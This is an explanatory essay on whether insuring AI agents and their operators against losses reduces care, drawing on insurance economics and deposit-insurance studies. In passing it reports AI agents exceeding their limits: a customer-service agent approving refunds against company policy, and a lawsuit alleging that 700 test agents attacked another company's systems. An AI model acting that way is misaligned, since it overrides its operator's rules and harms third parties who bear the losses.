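# Does insuring AI agents and their operators against losses make them less careful or less accurate?

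## What insurance changes in a decision to be careful

Insurance is a contract in which an insurer agrees to pay for certain losses that the insured may suffer or cause, in return for a fee called the premium. Spence and Zeckhauser, in *Insurance, Information, and Individual Action*, describe its purpose as protecting people who dislike risk from the full consequences of bad luck. But someone who no longer pays for a loss has less reason to prevent it or to keep its cost down. Economists call this effect moral hazard.

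The same problem now arises with AI agents, which plan and take actions with little human oversight. They approve refunds, phone businesses and change records, and some of those actions go wrong and cost money. A few specialist insurers have begun to cover such losses, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, while more than 60 insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies. Whether cover makes companies less careful, or their AI agents less accurate, depends on how it affects companies' decisions to pay for precautions.

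### The refund desk

A company might let an AI agent approve customer refunds. The company is the operator because it deploys the agent and decides its permissions, its checks and how much human review it gets. *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale* (Amla, 2026) describes a real case in which a customer service AI agent began approving refunds against company policy.

Suppose that without human review, the AI agent has a 10% chance each year of making a mistake that costs the company $100,000. Review costs $3,000 a year in staff time and cuts the chance to 4%. The average yearly loss is therefore $10,000 without review and $4,000 with it, or $7,000 including the cost of review.

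| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost of review | $0 | $3,000 |
| Average cost to an uninsured operator | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| Cost to a fully insured operator | premium | premium + $3,000 |
| Average payout by the insurer | $10,000 | $4,000 |

Without insurance, the operator spends $3,000 on review to prevent $6,000 of losses in an average year, so review is worth buying. If a policy pays the whole loss for a premium fixed in advance, review still costs the operator $3,000, but the insurer gets the $6,000 saving. A company that looks only at its own accounts then drops the review.

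The result depends on full cover and a fixed premium. If the operator bears the first part of each loss (a deductible) or a percentage of it (coinsurance), it keeps some of the saving from preventing losses. Economists base a general case for partial cover on this. A premium that fell whenever the operator added review would also encourage care.

Insurers can write some precautions into a contract but not others. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, give the number of fire extinguishers as something a policy can specify and a driver's attention as something it does not. They point out that moral hazard would not be an issue if a contract could fix every precaution in every circumstance. At the refund desk, a policy can require a person to sign off on every refund above $500, but it is much harder to require that person to read the request before clicking.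 Insurers of AI also have less information than insurers of buildings. CSIS reports that AI insurers cannot see which models their customers run, how the customers govern them, or whether their claimed controls exist.

### Care, and things that resemble a lack of it

Care means any step that takes money, time or effort and makes a loss less likely or smaller, such as testing, human review or checking a fact before answering. Insurance can lead an operator to drop such steps before a loss, which economists call ex ante moral hazard. It can also lead the operator to spend more freely after a loss, which they call ex post moral hazard. Suppose an AI agent has already paid out $100,000 wrongly. An uninsured operator would write to the customers to get some of it back and look for a cheap consultant to find the fault. If an insurer covers the loss and the investigation, the operator has little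 reason to recover the money and may hire much more expensive investigators.

From the evidence available in the 1990s, Baker (1996) concluded in *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* that insurance affects what people do to recover from a loss more than what they do to prevent one. Grignon, Hurley and colleagues, in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, relay a plausible reason for this in health, which is that the main harms of an illness are pain and the risk of dying. No insurance contract covers those, so insured people still have most of their reason to stay well. This reasoning applies only partly to AI agents, because when an agent pays a refund in error, the loss is almost entirely money, and an insurer can replace all of it.

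Care is also different from the amount of activity. If the insured operator keeps its review but lets the AI agent handle ten times as many refunds, losses will probably rise even though the operator is as careful with each refund as before. Parra and Winter separate the two because the rules of accident law affect them differently. Anyone reading claims data also has to separate them, since a rise in claims after a company buys cover may reflect laxer checks or more business. The extra business may be welcome, as long as the premium grows with it, because insurance is useful partly for letting people take worthwhile risks they would otherwise avoid.

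Claims data can also mislead because of adverse selection, in which riskier buyers seek more cover. Operators know more about their own AI agents than insurers do, and those with the least reliable agents gain most from cover. Parra and Winter distinguish adverse selection from moral hazard by timing. In adverse selection the buyer has private information when signing, whereas in moral hazard both sides know the same things at signing but the insurer does not observe what the buyer does afterwards. If insured operators suffer a big loss in 10% of years and uninsured operators in 4%, cover may have led the insured ones to drop their review. Or operators who never had review may have been the ones who bought cover, in which case insurance changed nobody's behaviour. To tell these apart, a researcher has to follow the same operators before and after they buy cover, or find a setting where something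 other than the operators' own riskiness determined who got it.

Accuracy is part of care because operators have to spend money or effort to improve it. An operator can reduce wrong answers by testing the AI agent, keeping its reference documents up to date, paying for a second check, or letting it decline to answer when it is unsure (abstention), which sends more customers to human staff. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" and awarded Jake Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family, and it answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's web page, which the answer linked to, ruled out applications after travel.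 Comparing the chatbot's answers with the fare rules would probably have caught the mistake.

Operators cannot prevent some errors, because the underlying model is only so capable. Moral hazard, where insurance leads operators to take less care, therefore concerns only the errors they could have prevented by spending more. Whether a model answers less carefully when its instructions mention that someone else will cover the loss is a separate question that only experiments on models can settle.

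### Who decides and who pays

At the refund desk, one company both decides how much to check and bears the loss, so without insurance it chooses the right amount of checking. Real incidents usually involve more parties, and those who make the decisions often aren't the ones who bear the costs.

The developer trains the underlying model and decides how much to test it before release. If the model causes losses, the developer may pay late or not at all. PYMNTS, a payments trade publication, reports in *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI after 700 AI agents allegedly attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the article, when a laboratory's test agents break into another company's systems, the hacked company pays for the cleanup. A laboratory that runs its own AI agents in a test is both developer and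 operator.

An operator that deploys an AI agent for customers decides its permissions and checks, and usually receives complaints first. Air Canada paid in the Moffatt case, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers holding businesses financially responsible for answers their chatbots invented.

The AI agent makes the individual choices, such as whether to grant a refund, but pays for none of them. When Air Canada in effect suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. A damages award or a higher premium can therefore change an AI agent's behaviour only through the people who train, configure or instruct it.

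Users set the task or rely on the answer. Subscribers to Grok Bot, an AI agent that phones businesses to negotiate bills and book appointments, are legally responsible for its calls, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). They choose whether it makes a call but have much less say over what happens during the call.

An injured third party may have no contract with any of the others and no control over the risk beyond its own precautions, yet it bears the loss unless a court or a settlement shifts it. The simple baseline from the refund desk example therefore doesn't hold here. If an AI agent's mistake hurts a stranger who never sues, review saves the operator nothing, with or without insurance. Parra and Winter accordingly treat liability insurance, which pays for harm to others, as a case with its own complications. Incentives are already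 complex before anyone buys a policy, and the victim has a stake in the policy because it may fund the compensation.

Insurance is one of several shields that can stand between a decision and its cost:

- Under an insurance policy, the insurer pays the loss in return for a premium.
- Under a vendor indemnity, the company that sold the model or the AI agent promises to pay its customer's losses.
- A liability cap limits what one party to a contract can recover from the other, so any loss above the cap stays with the party that suffered it.
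- In insolvency, a company that has caused more harm than its assets can cover pays what it has, and the victims bear the rest.
- In a government rescue, taxpayers absorb losses that would otherwise ruin a company or the people it owes.

These shields do not all affect care in the same way. An insurer loses money when its customer grows careless, so it has a reason to inspect the customer and can adjust the premium. Insolvency has no premium to adjust. Some shields also protect one party while exposing another. According to CSIS, vendors' liability caps push risk down to the companies that deploy AI, and from them to consumers. Such a cap can give the operator more reason to check and the vendor less. Government rescue of AI companies has so far only been proposed. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI catastrophes too large for private insurers, modeled on the Price-Anderson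 scheme for nuclear accidents.

### From bad character to a lower price

The term "moral hazard" comes from the insurance trade. "Hazard" was originally a dice game, and by the nineteenth century fire insurers used the word for anything that caused a fire or made one more likely. They then added "moral". The earliest use that Baker found is in Arthur Ducat's 1862 fire insurance guide, which defined moral hazard as the danger from motives to destroy property by fire or to permit its destruction.

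These insurers used "moral hazard" both for careless people who seek cover and for cover that makes people careless, which economists now treat as separate problems. The Aetna company's guide of 1867 told its sales representatives to look into an applicant's habits, debts and quarrels. It also warned them never to write a contract under which the insured would profit from a fire, since that meant "offering a premium for carelessness and roguery". Insurers charged more to cover a wooden house than a brick one, but they usually refused applicants of doubtful character at any price.

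Kenneth Arrow brought the term "moral hazard" into health economics in a 1963 article on medical care. According to Grignon and colleagues, he used it for the fact that insured people use more health services for a given illness than uninsured people do, and he saw this as a practical limit on what insurance could offer. Mark Pauly replied in a short 1968 comment that objected to the term's moral overtones. Insured patients face a lower price for treatment, so they buy more of it, as people do with any other good whose price falls. Pauly considered this rational, not immoral. According to Penn LDI's history *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, the comment's key insight was that full cover may not be optimal.

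*The economics of moral hazard* (2010), a reprint of Pauly's comment, also argues that the problem hurts the insured themselves, because fully covered patients demand care as though it were free but pay for it through their premiums. The same can happen with the refund desk. Suppose a thousand such companies share an insurance pool, all with review in place, and each pays a $4,000 premium that just covers average losses. If one company drops its review, the pool's expected payouts rise by $6,000, or $6 per member, so that company saves $3,000 and pays only $6 more in premium. Every other member has the same incentive. Once all of them have dropped their review, the premium is $10,000 and each company is $3,000 a year worse off than if all had kept it. On Pauly's reasoning, some may sensibly decide that full cover at $10,000 is not worth buying.

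Arrow and Pauly continued to disagree about how far price explains behaviour. Arrow emphasised trust and professional obligation, especially among doctors, while Pauly thought economists should rely on prices and incomes until someone had a theory to predict how trust changes. This matters for companies too, since an engineer may keep running a check out of professional habit long after it stops being financially worthwhile.

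Baker objects more broadly to the economic model's assumptions that money fully makes up for the loss, that the insured controls whether the loss happens, and that insurers do nothing to offset the weaker incentive to be careful. At the refund desk, money does make up for a refund paid in error, but it does less to make up for customers lost because an AI agent wrongly refused refunds. The operator controls the review but usually not the underlying model, which the developer may change. An insurer that inspects the review, or charges more when it lapses, restores some of the incentive to be careful.

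## Why theory predicts less care under full cover

The refund desk company dropped its review because it compared two sums of money under a fixed premium. The standard economic model of insurance also assumes that customers dislike risk, which gives them a reason to buy cover. The premium equals the payouts the insurer expects, as in the pool of refund companies. The insurer cannot see how much care any one customer takes after signing, and this alone makes full cover a bad buy.

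### The insured's problem

In Parra and Winter's model, the insured starts with wealth *w* and may suffer a loss *x* between zero and some maximum. The insured takes an amount of care *a*, and *f*(*x*; *a*) gives the likelihood of each size of loss at that amount of care. More care shifts the odds towards smaller losses. A policy has a premium *r* and pays *I*(*x*) for a loss of *x*, so the insured ends the year with *w* − *r* − *x* + *I*(*x*).

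A utility function *u* turns this final wealth into satisfaction. It rises with wealth, but more and more slowly, so losing $50,000 hurts the insured more than gaining $50,000 pleases it. That is how the model expresses dislike of risk. Care has a cost of its own, *v*(*a*), and each extra bit of care costs more than the last. The insured's expected satisfaction is then

∫ *u*(*w* − *r* − *x* + *I*(*x*)) *f*(*x*; *a*) d*x* − *v*(*a*)

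The integral adds up the satisfaction from every possible loss, weighted by how likely that loss is. The best policy makes the total as large as possible within two limits. The premium must at least match the expected payout, ∫ *I*(*x*) *f*(*x*; *a*) d*x*, or the insurer would lose money. And because the policy cannot fix the amount of care, the insured chooses it afterwards to suit itself. It adds care until

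∫ *u*(*w* − *r* − *x* + *I*(*x*)) *f*ₐ(*x*; *a*) d*x* = *v*′(*a*)

*f*ₐ is the change in the likelihood of a loss of size *x* when care rises slightly, and it is negative for losses that care makes rarer. The left side is the insured's gain from slightly better odds, and *v*′(*a*) is the burden of the extra care. The premium does not change with *a* in this condition because the insured has already agreed to it.

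Under full cover, *I*(*x*) equals *x*, so the insured ends up with *w* − *r* whatever happens and gains nothing from better odds. In the formula, *u* becomes a constant, and the *f*ₐ terms add up to zero because probabilities always sum to one. This makes the left side zero, so the insured takes only the care that costs it nothing.

### Some cover is worth having, but full cover is not

To find the best policy, Parra and Winter work out what happens when a policy pays slightly more. The insured takes a little less care, but this barely affects its own satisfaction because it had already chosen the level of care that was best for itself. The remaining effects are that the insured receives more after a loss, pays a higher premium for the extra cover, and pays a further increase because the insurer expects it to be less careful. Only the last effect comes from moral hazard.

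A little cover is always better than none, however strong the moral hazard. When the insured has no cover, the insurer loses nothing if the insured takes less care, so the moral hazard effect is zero. Adding a little cover raises the premium by the average payment, but the payments arrive after losses, when the insured is poorer and values each dollar more.

With full cover, the insured has the same wealth in every outcome, so an extra dollar is always worth the same to it. Giving up a small part of that cover for a slightly lower premium therefore leaves it almost no worse off. But bearing a small part of the loss gives it a reason to take some care, which lowers expected payouts and so lowers the premium further. Some policy just short of full cover is therefore always better than full cover.

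Suppose the refund desk's owner has $200,000 and values wealth by its square root, a common textbook choice. As before, review costs $3,000 and cuts the yearly chance of a $100,000 loss from 10% to 4%. The last column gives the certain sum that the owner would value as much as each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Premium | Does the owner pay for review? | Equivalent certain wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
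| No cover | $0 | Yes | $192,300 |
| $50,000 of cover, review hidden from the insurer | $2,000 | Yes | $192,900 |
| Full cover, review hidden from the insurer | $10,000 | No | $190,000 |
| Full cover, insurer sees and prices the review | $4,000 | Yes | $193,000 |

When the insurer can't see whether the owner reviews the agent's work, full cover is worse for the owner than no cover. Half cover comes within about $100 of the ideal, because it removes the worst of the risk but leaves the owner with enough of the loss to make review worthwhile.

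The argument that leaving the owner a small part of the loss is enough to restore some care depends on care being able to rise in small steps. Review is all or nothing, so leaving the owner with the first $1,000 of a loss would not restore it. With these numbers, the owner has to bear a little over $47,000 of the loss before review is worthwhile.

### When a larger loss should mean a larger share

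It seems natural for the insured's share to grow with the loss, since large losses cost the insurer most. Parra and Winter show that this does not follow in general. In the best policy, the payment for each size of loss satisfies

*u*′(*w* − *r* − *x* + *I*(*x*)) × [1 + *μ* *f*ₐ(*x*; *a*) / *f*(*x*; *a*)] = *λ*

The term *u*′ is the value to the insured of one more dollar, which is high when the insured is poor. The numbers *λ* and *μ* are the same for every size of loss. *λ* reflects the cost of raising the premium, and *μ* measures how much the need to encourage care restricts the policy. If the insurer could set the amount of care, *μ* would be zero, and the insured would have the same wealth however large the loss.

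When *μ* is positive, how the insurer and the insured share a loss depends on the ratio *f*ₐ/*f*, the proportional change in the loss's likelihood when care rises slightly. If the ratio is strongly negative, more care would have made the loss much less likely, so the loss is strong evidence of low care. The bracket is then small, so *u*′ must be large for the equation to hold. The insured must therefore be poorer after such a loss, and so must bear more of it.

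Under the monotone likelihood ratio property, this ratio never rises as the loss grows, so a larger loss is at least as strong a sign of low care as a smaller one. As a result, the dollar amount the insured bears never falls as the loss grows.

Parra and Winter give an example in which a smaller loss can be a stronger sign of carelessness than a larger one. Losses can be 1, 2, 3 or 4 units. A careless insured has probabilities of 10%, 40%, 10% and 40% of suffering them, in that order, and a careful one has probabilities close to 40%, 10%, 40% and 10%. Care lowers the average loss, but losses of 2 and 4 are stronger signs of carelessness than losses of 1 and 3. The best policy therefore leaves the insured with more of the loss at 2 and 4 than at 1 and 3.

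An operator of AI agents could easily be in a similar position. Suppose weak checking lets through many medium-sized refund errors, while the rare enormous losses come from a fault in the underlying model that the operator's checks would not catch. An enormous loss would then be weak evidence of how careful the operator was, and making the operator bear more of it would add risk without encouraging much care.

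The same mathematics applies beyond insurance. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, models any arrangement in which one party takes an action that the other cannot see and the two share the result, such as employment or the delegation of decisions. Holmstrom reads the likelihood ratio as a measure of how strongly a result suggests that the hidden action fell short, with penalties in proportion, but adds that this reading is not quite accurate, because anyone who knows the contract can already work out what a rational party will do under it. In insurance terms, the insurer has to set the insured's share of a loss in advance to give the insured a reason to be careful, rather than to punish carelessness it has discovered.

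Holmstrom proves that even the best contract falls short of what the parties could achieve if the action were visible. In his example, a repairer's unseen effort affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down. With his chosen numbers, the best contract based on running time alone gets half the effort that would be ideal if the owner could watch. In his model, a plain deductible is the best policy when care affects only how often accidents happen, not how large they are. He also shows that any further evidence about the action, however noisy, improves the contract if it is free to collect and use.

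### When the insurer can see the care

All these results depend on the insurer not observing care. Shavell's *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979) analyses both the case where the insurer observes care and the case where it does not. His *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* compares the two cases again, with a worked example.

In the example, a precaution costs $1,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. If the insurer can observe the precaution and adjust the premium for it, full cover falls from $10,000 to $7,000. The insured spends $1,000 to save $3,000 and remains fully covered. Full cover does not weaken care here, because the lower premium replaces the incentive that the risk of loss would otherwise provide.

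If the insurer cannot see whether the customer takes the precaution, a fully covered customer skips it and pays a $10,000 premium. Shavell then considers a policy that pays only $60,000. The customer is still liable for the other $40,000, so cutting the chance of a loss by three percentage points is worth $1,200 to them, and the precaution is worth its price. The insurer can then charge $4,200, which is 7% of $60,000. Shavell calculates that a customer who has $150,000 and values wealth by its square root is better off with the smaller policy than with full cover.

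Shavell also says that this does not always work. Sometimes a customer would take a precaution only if they kept so much of the risk that no one would want the policy. The customer then goes without the precaution, even though it costs less than the harm it would prevent.

Insurers can also check care after a claim. Shavell says that an insurer that cannot see precautions when it sells the policy, but can establish them later, can refuse to pay if the insured fell below an agreed level. This gives the insured the same reason to take precautions. A later check also catches lapses that a check on the day of sale would miss, such as the company stopping its review of the refund desk a month later. But CSIS found that AI insurers often cannot tell whether customers have the controls they claim, so much of today's AI cover is probably closer to the case where the insurer cannot observe care.

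In Arnott and Stiglitz (1986), policies specify the level of care and insure fully when insurers can observe care for free, but insure only in part when observing it is expensive. An operator that lets its insurer read the AI agent's logs might therefore be able to buy more complete cover without becoming less careful.

The type of liability matters too. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, as the tribunal found Air Canada had. In Shavell's example, nobody would buy cover to be negligent, because the policy would cost $10,000 and the precaution that removes the liability costs only $1,000. Companies buy cover anyway because courts make mistakes and employees sometimes slip despite good supervision. Shavell expects policies to pay for such failures but exclude ones the insured could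 easily have avoided, such as a deliberate decision to ignore a safety rule. An AI agent's mistakes are often like an employee's slips, since the operator controls the agent's permissions and checks but not each choice it makes. A decision to run the agent with no checks is closer to the failures Shavell expects policies to exclude.

Shavell (1982), in *On Liability and Insurance*, concludes that selling liability insurance is socially desirable even though it changes incentives to take care. As long as injurers pay for all the harm they cause, victims receive full compensation with or without insurance, so a ban would only take away protection that injurers want. This conclusion can change when injurers have too few assets to pay or can expect to avoid being sued. Some lawmakers have concluded from the moral hazard argument that liability insurance should not exist. Several European countries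 resisted it in the nineteenth century, and the Soviet Union banned it completely.

### Losses that no policy repays

In the model, the insured can lose only money, and the insurer can repay all of it. If a loss would also cause harm that no policy repays, such as pain, a damaged reputation or lost customers, the insured has a reason to make it less likely, even under full cover.

At the refund desk, review costs $3,000 and cuts the chance of an accident by six percentage points. A fully insured company that looks only at average costs will therefore keep the review if each accident does more than $50,000 of harm that the policy does not repay. A deductible would have to reach the same $50,000 to have this effect. In the model, uninsurable harm works like a deductible, except that the insurer cannot adjust it.

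The strength of this incentive depends on who suffers the harm. A fully insured driver can still be hurt in a crash, but when an operator's AI agent injures a stranger, the operator suffers only through damages, which liability insurance may pay, and through any harm to its reputation. Shavell points out that court awards for death and other harms that money cannot measure may be too low to encourage enough care, even without insurance.

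The risk of losing customers should do more to keep operators careful about visible failures than about quiet ones, because reputation suffers only when customers find out. An AI agent that publicly gives away money may embarrass its operator, but one that wrongly refuses one refund in fifty may harm customers unnoticed.

Overlapping protection can weaken the incentive to be careful. Parra and Winter's model assumes that the insured holds a single policy, and they note that insurers restrict payments when a customer has other cover. An operator's policy might leave it to pay the first $50,000 of each loss, while a vendor promises to reimburse that $50,000. Each contract would leave someone with a reason to be careful, but the operator, which runs the checks, would have no money at stake.

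### Why a company would buy cover at all

People insure their houses because a fire could ruin them financially. A large company's reason to buy insurance is less obvious, because its shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so a fire or lawsuit at one hardly affects their total wealth. The standard view in corporate finance is that such a company should be risk neutral, meaning it should care only about the average result.

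A risk-neutral company has no reason to buy even partial cover. At a premium equal to expected payouts, insurance weakens its incentive to take care and gives it no benefit in return. It can instead keep the whole loss and choose the right amount of care, which is why Holmstrom sets the risk-neutral case aside as one where the parties can avoid the incentive problem. Real premiums make cover a worse deal still, because they include a loading for the insurer's costs and profit. In a model of accident law, Franzoni (2026) finds that the efficient standard of care depends on this loading, the cost of precautions and the harm they prevent, but not on individuals' attitudes to risk.

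A deductible in an AI policy doesn't prove that the insurer fears carelessness. Holmstrom notes that in Arrow's earlier analysis, loading the premium could be enough to make a deductible the best choice, even without moral hazard.

But companies buy a great deal of insurance. Some, probably including the typical AI start-up, are owned by a few people with most of their wealth in the business, and these companies behave much more like the cautious policyholder in the model. Others may need cash quickly after a disaster. Mayers and Smith (1982), in *On the Corporate Demand for Insurance*, point to the services that come with a policy, such as claims processing, which insurers do more cheaply than most companies can because they handle so many claims. Parra and Winter suggest that corporate insurance is often best understood as buying expertise in assessing and reducing risks.

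Insurance might make companies more careful if they buy it for the insurer's expertise. A Cato Institute article on insurance as a substitute for regulation argues that it can reduce moral hazard, because insurers supply both the incentive and the know-how that companies often lack. An insurer that pays the losses has a good reason to give sound advice, but it needs to know more than its customer about how losses happen. Insurers with only a handful of claims about AI agents may not have that advantage, which fire insurers built up over decades of claims. Advice also doesn't give a fully covered operator a financial reason to follow it.

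### The size of the effect

Theory alone gives little indication of how much insurance reduces care. That depends on how much each precaution costs and how many losses it prevents, and the model takes both as given. At the refund desk, if review cost $300 instead of $3,000, a company that looked only at average costs would keep it as long as it bore at least $5,000 of each loss. If review cost $5,700, the company would have to bear at least $95,000. Depending on these numbers, a small deductible could be enough to preserve review, or the policy might have to cover almost nothing.

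Even the direction of the effect is less certain under partial cover. Full cover removes the financial incentive to take care the insurer can't observe, but each increase in cover need not reduce care a little. *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard* (1988), by Arnott and Stiglitz, shows that care need not change steadily, or even smoothly, as the terms of a policy change. A slightly higher deductible could have no effect on care, or it could lead the insured to adopt a whole new precaution. Care in refund review, for example, doesn't change until the owner's share passes about $47,000.

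The proofs also take the insured's choice to be the point where the benefit of slightly more care equals the burden. This shortcut is valid only if that point is the insured's best choice. Parra and Winter call the conditions that guarantee this restrictive, and they use the shortcut because it is conventional. The model also leaves out future premiums, which can rise after a claim and restore some of the incentive to take care.

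The model also omits the sense of professional obligation that Arrow emphasised, which could keep up care after the financial incentive is gone. Parra and Winter accept that full liability insurance could in theory reduce care so much that society would be better off without it, but add that "empirically this may not be an important effect".

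## Deposit insurance: when customers stop watching the bank

Theory leaves uncertain how insurance affects care. Banking is a good place to measure the effect because governments have introduced deposit insurance at known dates and have often left some banks out. Deposit insurance is a promise, usually backed by a government, to repay depositors if their bank fails. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits, generally up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and charges banks a premium.

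At the refund desk, the same company bought the insurance and stopped checking. With deposit insurance, the depositors are insured, but the bank decides how much risk to take. The insurance makes the bank less careful indirectly, because its customers no longer have a reason to watch it.

Depositors lend money to a bank, and its owners invest it together with some money of their own, called capital. The owners keep any gains beyond what they owe depositors, but they can lose at most their capital, and depositors bear any further losses. Uninsured depositors therefore have a reason to find out what the bank does with their money, and to demand more interest or leave if it looks risky. This pressure, which economists call market discipline, makes risk expensive for the bank because it has to pay more to borrow when its loans are doubtful.

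Insured depositors can ignore how risky their bank is, so a risky bank can borrow from them as cheaply as a safe one. If the insurer also charges both banks the same premium, the risky bank's owners keep the gains from good years while the insurer covers the losses from the worst ones.

### The guarantee as an option

Suppose a bank has $4 million of capital and $96 million of insured deposits, which pay no interest, and lends the whole $100 million for a year. In the table, the two outcomes in each pair are equally likely.

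| What the bank does | Value of its loans after a year | Owners receive, on average | Insurer pays, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe loans | $100m | $4m | $0 |
| Risky loans | $120m or $80m | $12m | $8m |
| Riskier loans | $140m or $60m | $22m | $18m |
| Risky loans that lose money on average | $115m or $75m | $9.5m | $10.5m |

The first three choices have the same average value, but the owners do better as the spread of outcomes widens, and the insurer pays for the difference. In the last row the loans lose $5 million on average, but the owners still prefer them to safe ones.

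Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, treated the guarantee as a put option, the right to sell something at a price fixed in advance. When the loans are worth only $80 million, the owners in effect sell them to the insurer for the $96 million that the bank owes its depositors. When the loans are worth more than $96 million, the owners keep them. Like any option, this right is worth more when the range of possible outcomes is wider.

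Merton's formula gives the value of the guarantee per dollar of deposits:

*g* = Φ(*h*₂) − Φ(*h*₁)/*d*

Here *d* is deposits divided by the value of the bank's assets, and *s* is the typical proportional swing in that value before the insurer next examines the bank. *h*₁ equals (ln *d* − *s*²/2)/*s*, and *h*₂ equals *h*₁ + *s*. Φ(*h*) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below *h*. For a bank with $96 of deposits per $100 of assets, the guarantee is worth about 0.6 cents per dollar of deposits if the swing is 5% and about 2.3 cents if it is 10%, so doubling the swing nearly quadruples the guarantee's value.

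From 1935 to 1989, American banks paid at most 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits for deposit insurance, whatever risks they took. By Merton's reasoning, this gave them a constant incentive to take more risk. The puzzle is why most banks did not act on that incentive for so long.

### Insured and uninsured banks in the same towns

Eight American states passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917, before the FDIC existed. The laws covered state-chartered banks but excluded national banks, which held federal charters and often operated in the same towns. Calomiris and Jaremski (2016) used this split in *Stealing Deposits* to measure the effects of insurance. They collected balance sheets from 1900 to 1920 for 9,027 state banks and 1,925 national banks in six of these states and their uninsured neighbours. They compared changes at insured banks with those at national banks in the same state,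 and adjusted for differences in growth between state and national banks across the region.

Insurance raised a bank's deposits by about 31% and its loans by about 25% relative to these comparisons. It also left the bank with less protection against failure, as cash fell by 3.5 percentage points of assets and capital by 2.6 points. National banks in the same states lost deposits but held more cash and capital than before, as one would expect if their customers were still watching them.

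Nebraska and South Dakota both passed deposit insurance laws in 1909, but the laws did not take effect until 1911 in Nebraska and 1916 in South Dakota. These delays provide a check on these results. If local conditions had caused both the laws and the growth of state banks, deposits should have moved in 1909. The large moves came only after the insurance funds began operating.

Calomiris and Jaremski also looked at whether depositors were watching their banks. Before insurance, deposits tended to leave banks that had lent out more of their assets, held less capital or owned more foreclosed property. At insured banks these warning signs had almost no effect on deposits, although thin capital still had a small one.

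Most of this happened during a boom. Crop prices nearly doubled between 1914 and 1919, and insured banks lent heavily to expanding farmers. Once Calomiris and Jaremski allowed for how much each county gained from crop prices, the remaining effect of insurance on deposits was about a third as large and no longer statistically significant. Insurance therefore had much less effect where banks had few opportunities for risky lending. A study of quiet years would have found a small effect and understated the risk.

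Prices collapsed after 1920, and all the state insurance systems suspended operations during the decade. Only depositors in Texas escaped losses. Depositors had stopped watching their banks because they relied on a promise that nobody could keep, since the insurance funds were small and the states had not guaranteed them.

Insurance generally had weaker effects on risk in Kansas, where it was voluntary, than in Nebraska and South Dakota, where it was compulsory. Safer Kansas banks tended to stay out, and by 1920 banks outside the scheme had capital of about 17% of assets, against 13% for members. The Kansas scheme therefore had adverse selection as well as moral hazard, and its fund was left insuring the weaker banks.

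Aldunate (2019), in *Deposit Insurance, Bank Risk-Taking, and Failures*, studied the same state schemes. He too found that insured banks attracted more deposits, and that they paid less for their funding, but unlike Calomiris and Jaremski he found no overall effect on risk-taking or failure rates. Calomiris and Jaremski had criticised an early draft for comparing only three pairs of states, one year before insurance and one year after, when the effects in their own data grew over several years.

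### Bolivia's loan officers

Bolivia introduced deposit insurance in December 2001. Ioannidou and Penas (2008), in *Deposit Insurance and Bank Risk-Taking*, examined 31,374 loans that banks there made to 2,647 firms between 1999 and 2003. The country's credit registry recorded the rating, from 1 (best) to 5 (in default), that a bank gave each borrower when it made a loan. These ratings are a better measure of risk than balance sheets, which show it only roughly, so Ioannidou and Penas could see whether banks were knowingly lending to worse borrowers.

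After deposit insurance began, banks made riskier loans. The chance that a new loan went to a borrower rated worse than 1 rose by six to seven percentage points, in a sample where the predicted chance was about 12%. These ratings tracked risk, since 40% of the loans with worse ratings later fell more than 30 days behind on payments, compared with 14% of the rest. Banks charged more interest on the riskier loans, but they did not protect themselves in other ways. They asked for collateral less often than before, and the loans were no shorter.

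Before deposit insurance, a bank with the top credit rating paid no more than 2.5% on dollar savings accounts, while banks several grades lower paid at least 4.5%. Afterwards, no bank paid more than 2.5%, and the link between a bank's rating and the interest it paid disappeared. The banks whose deposit costs fell most later made more risky loans.

Large depositors seem to have done most of the watching. Before insurance, a bank whose share of large deposits was 11 percentage points higher than another's was about 40% less likely to make a risky loan. After insurance, the difference disappeared, even though the scheme covered only about 60% of private deposits on average. The model in the previous section implies that leaving the insured with part of a loss preserves some care, but in Bolivia, leaving an average of about 40% of private deposits uninsured was apparently not enough to keep depositors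 watching their banks.

All Bolivian banks joined at once, so Ioannidou and Penas had no uninsured group to compare them with. A banking crisis was under way in neighbouring Argentina when the law passed. Their results depend on controls for the state of the economy and on differences between banks, such as the share of large deposits, that match what the theory predicts. This is weaker evidence of causation than the American comparison, but it measures risk more directly.

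Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, studied 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and also found that explicit deposit insurance made banking crises more likely. The effect was stronger where cover was more generous, where governments ran the scheme, where banks could set their own interest rates, and where courts, regulators and other institutions were weak. Calomiris and Jaremski note that such comparisons are difficult because a country may adopt insurance when its banks are already in trouble. *Deposit insurance adoption and bank risk taking* (2013), also a cross-country study, traced the added risk mainly to thinner capital. After adoption, banks' distance to default, a measure of how large a shock would wipe out their capital, fell by 15%.

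### Banks with something to lose

For decades, federal deposit insurance charged American banks a flat premium, and few banks failed. Then, in the 1980s, an average of almost 100 banks a year failed, the highest rate in fifty years. Because the insurance was in place throughout, it cannot by itself explain why failures rose when they did.

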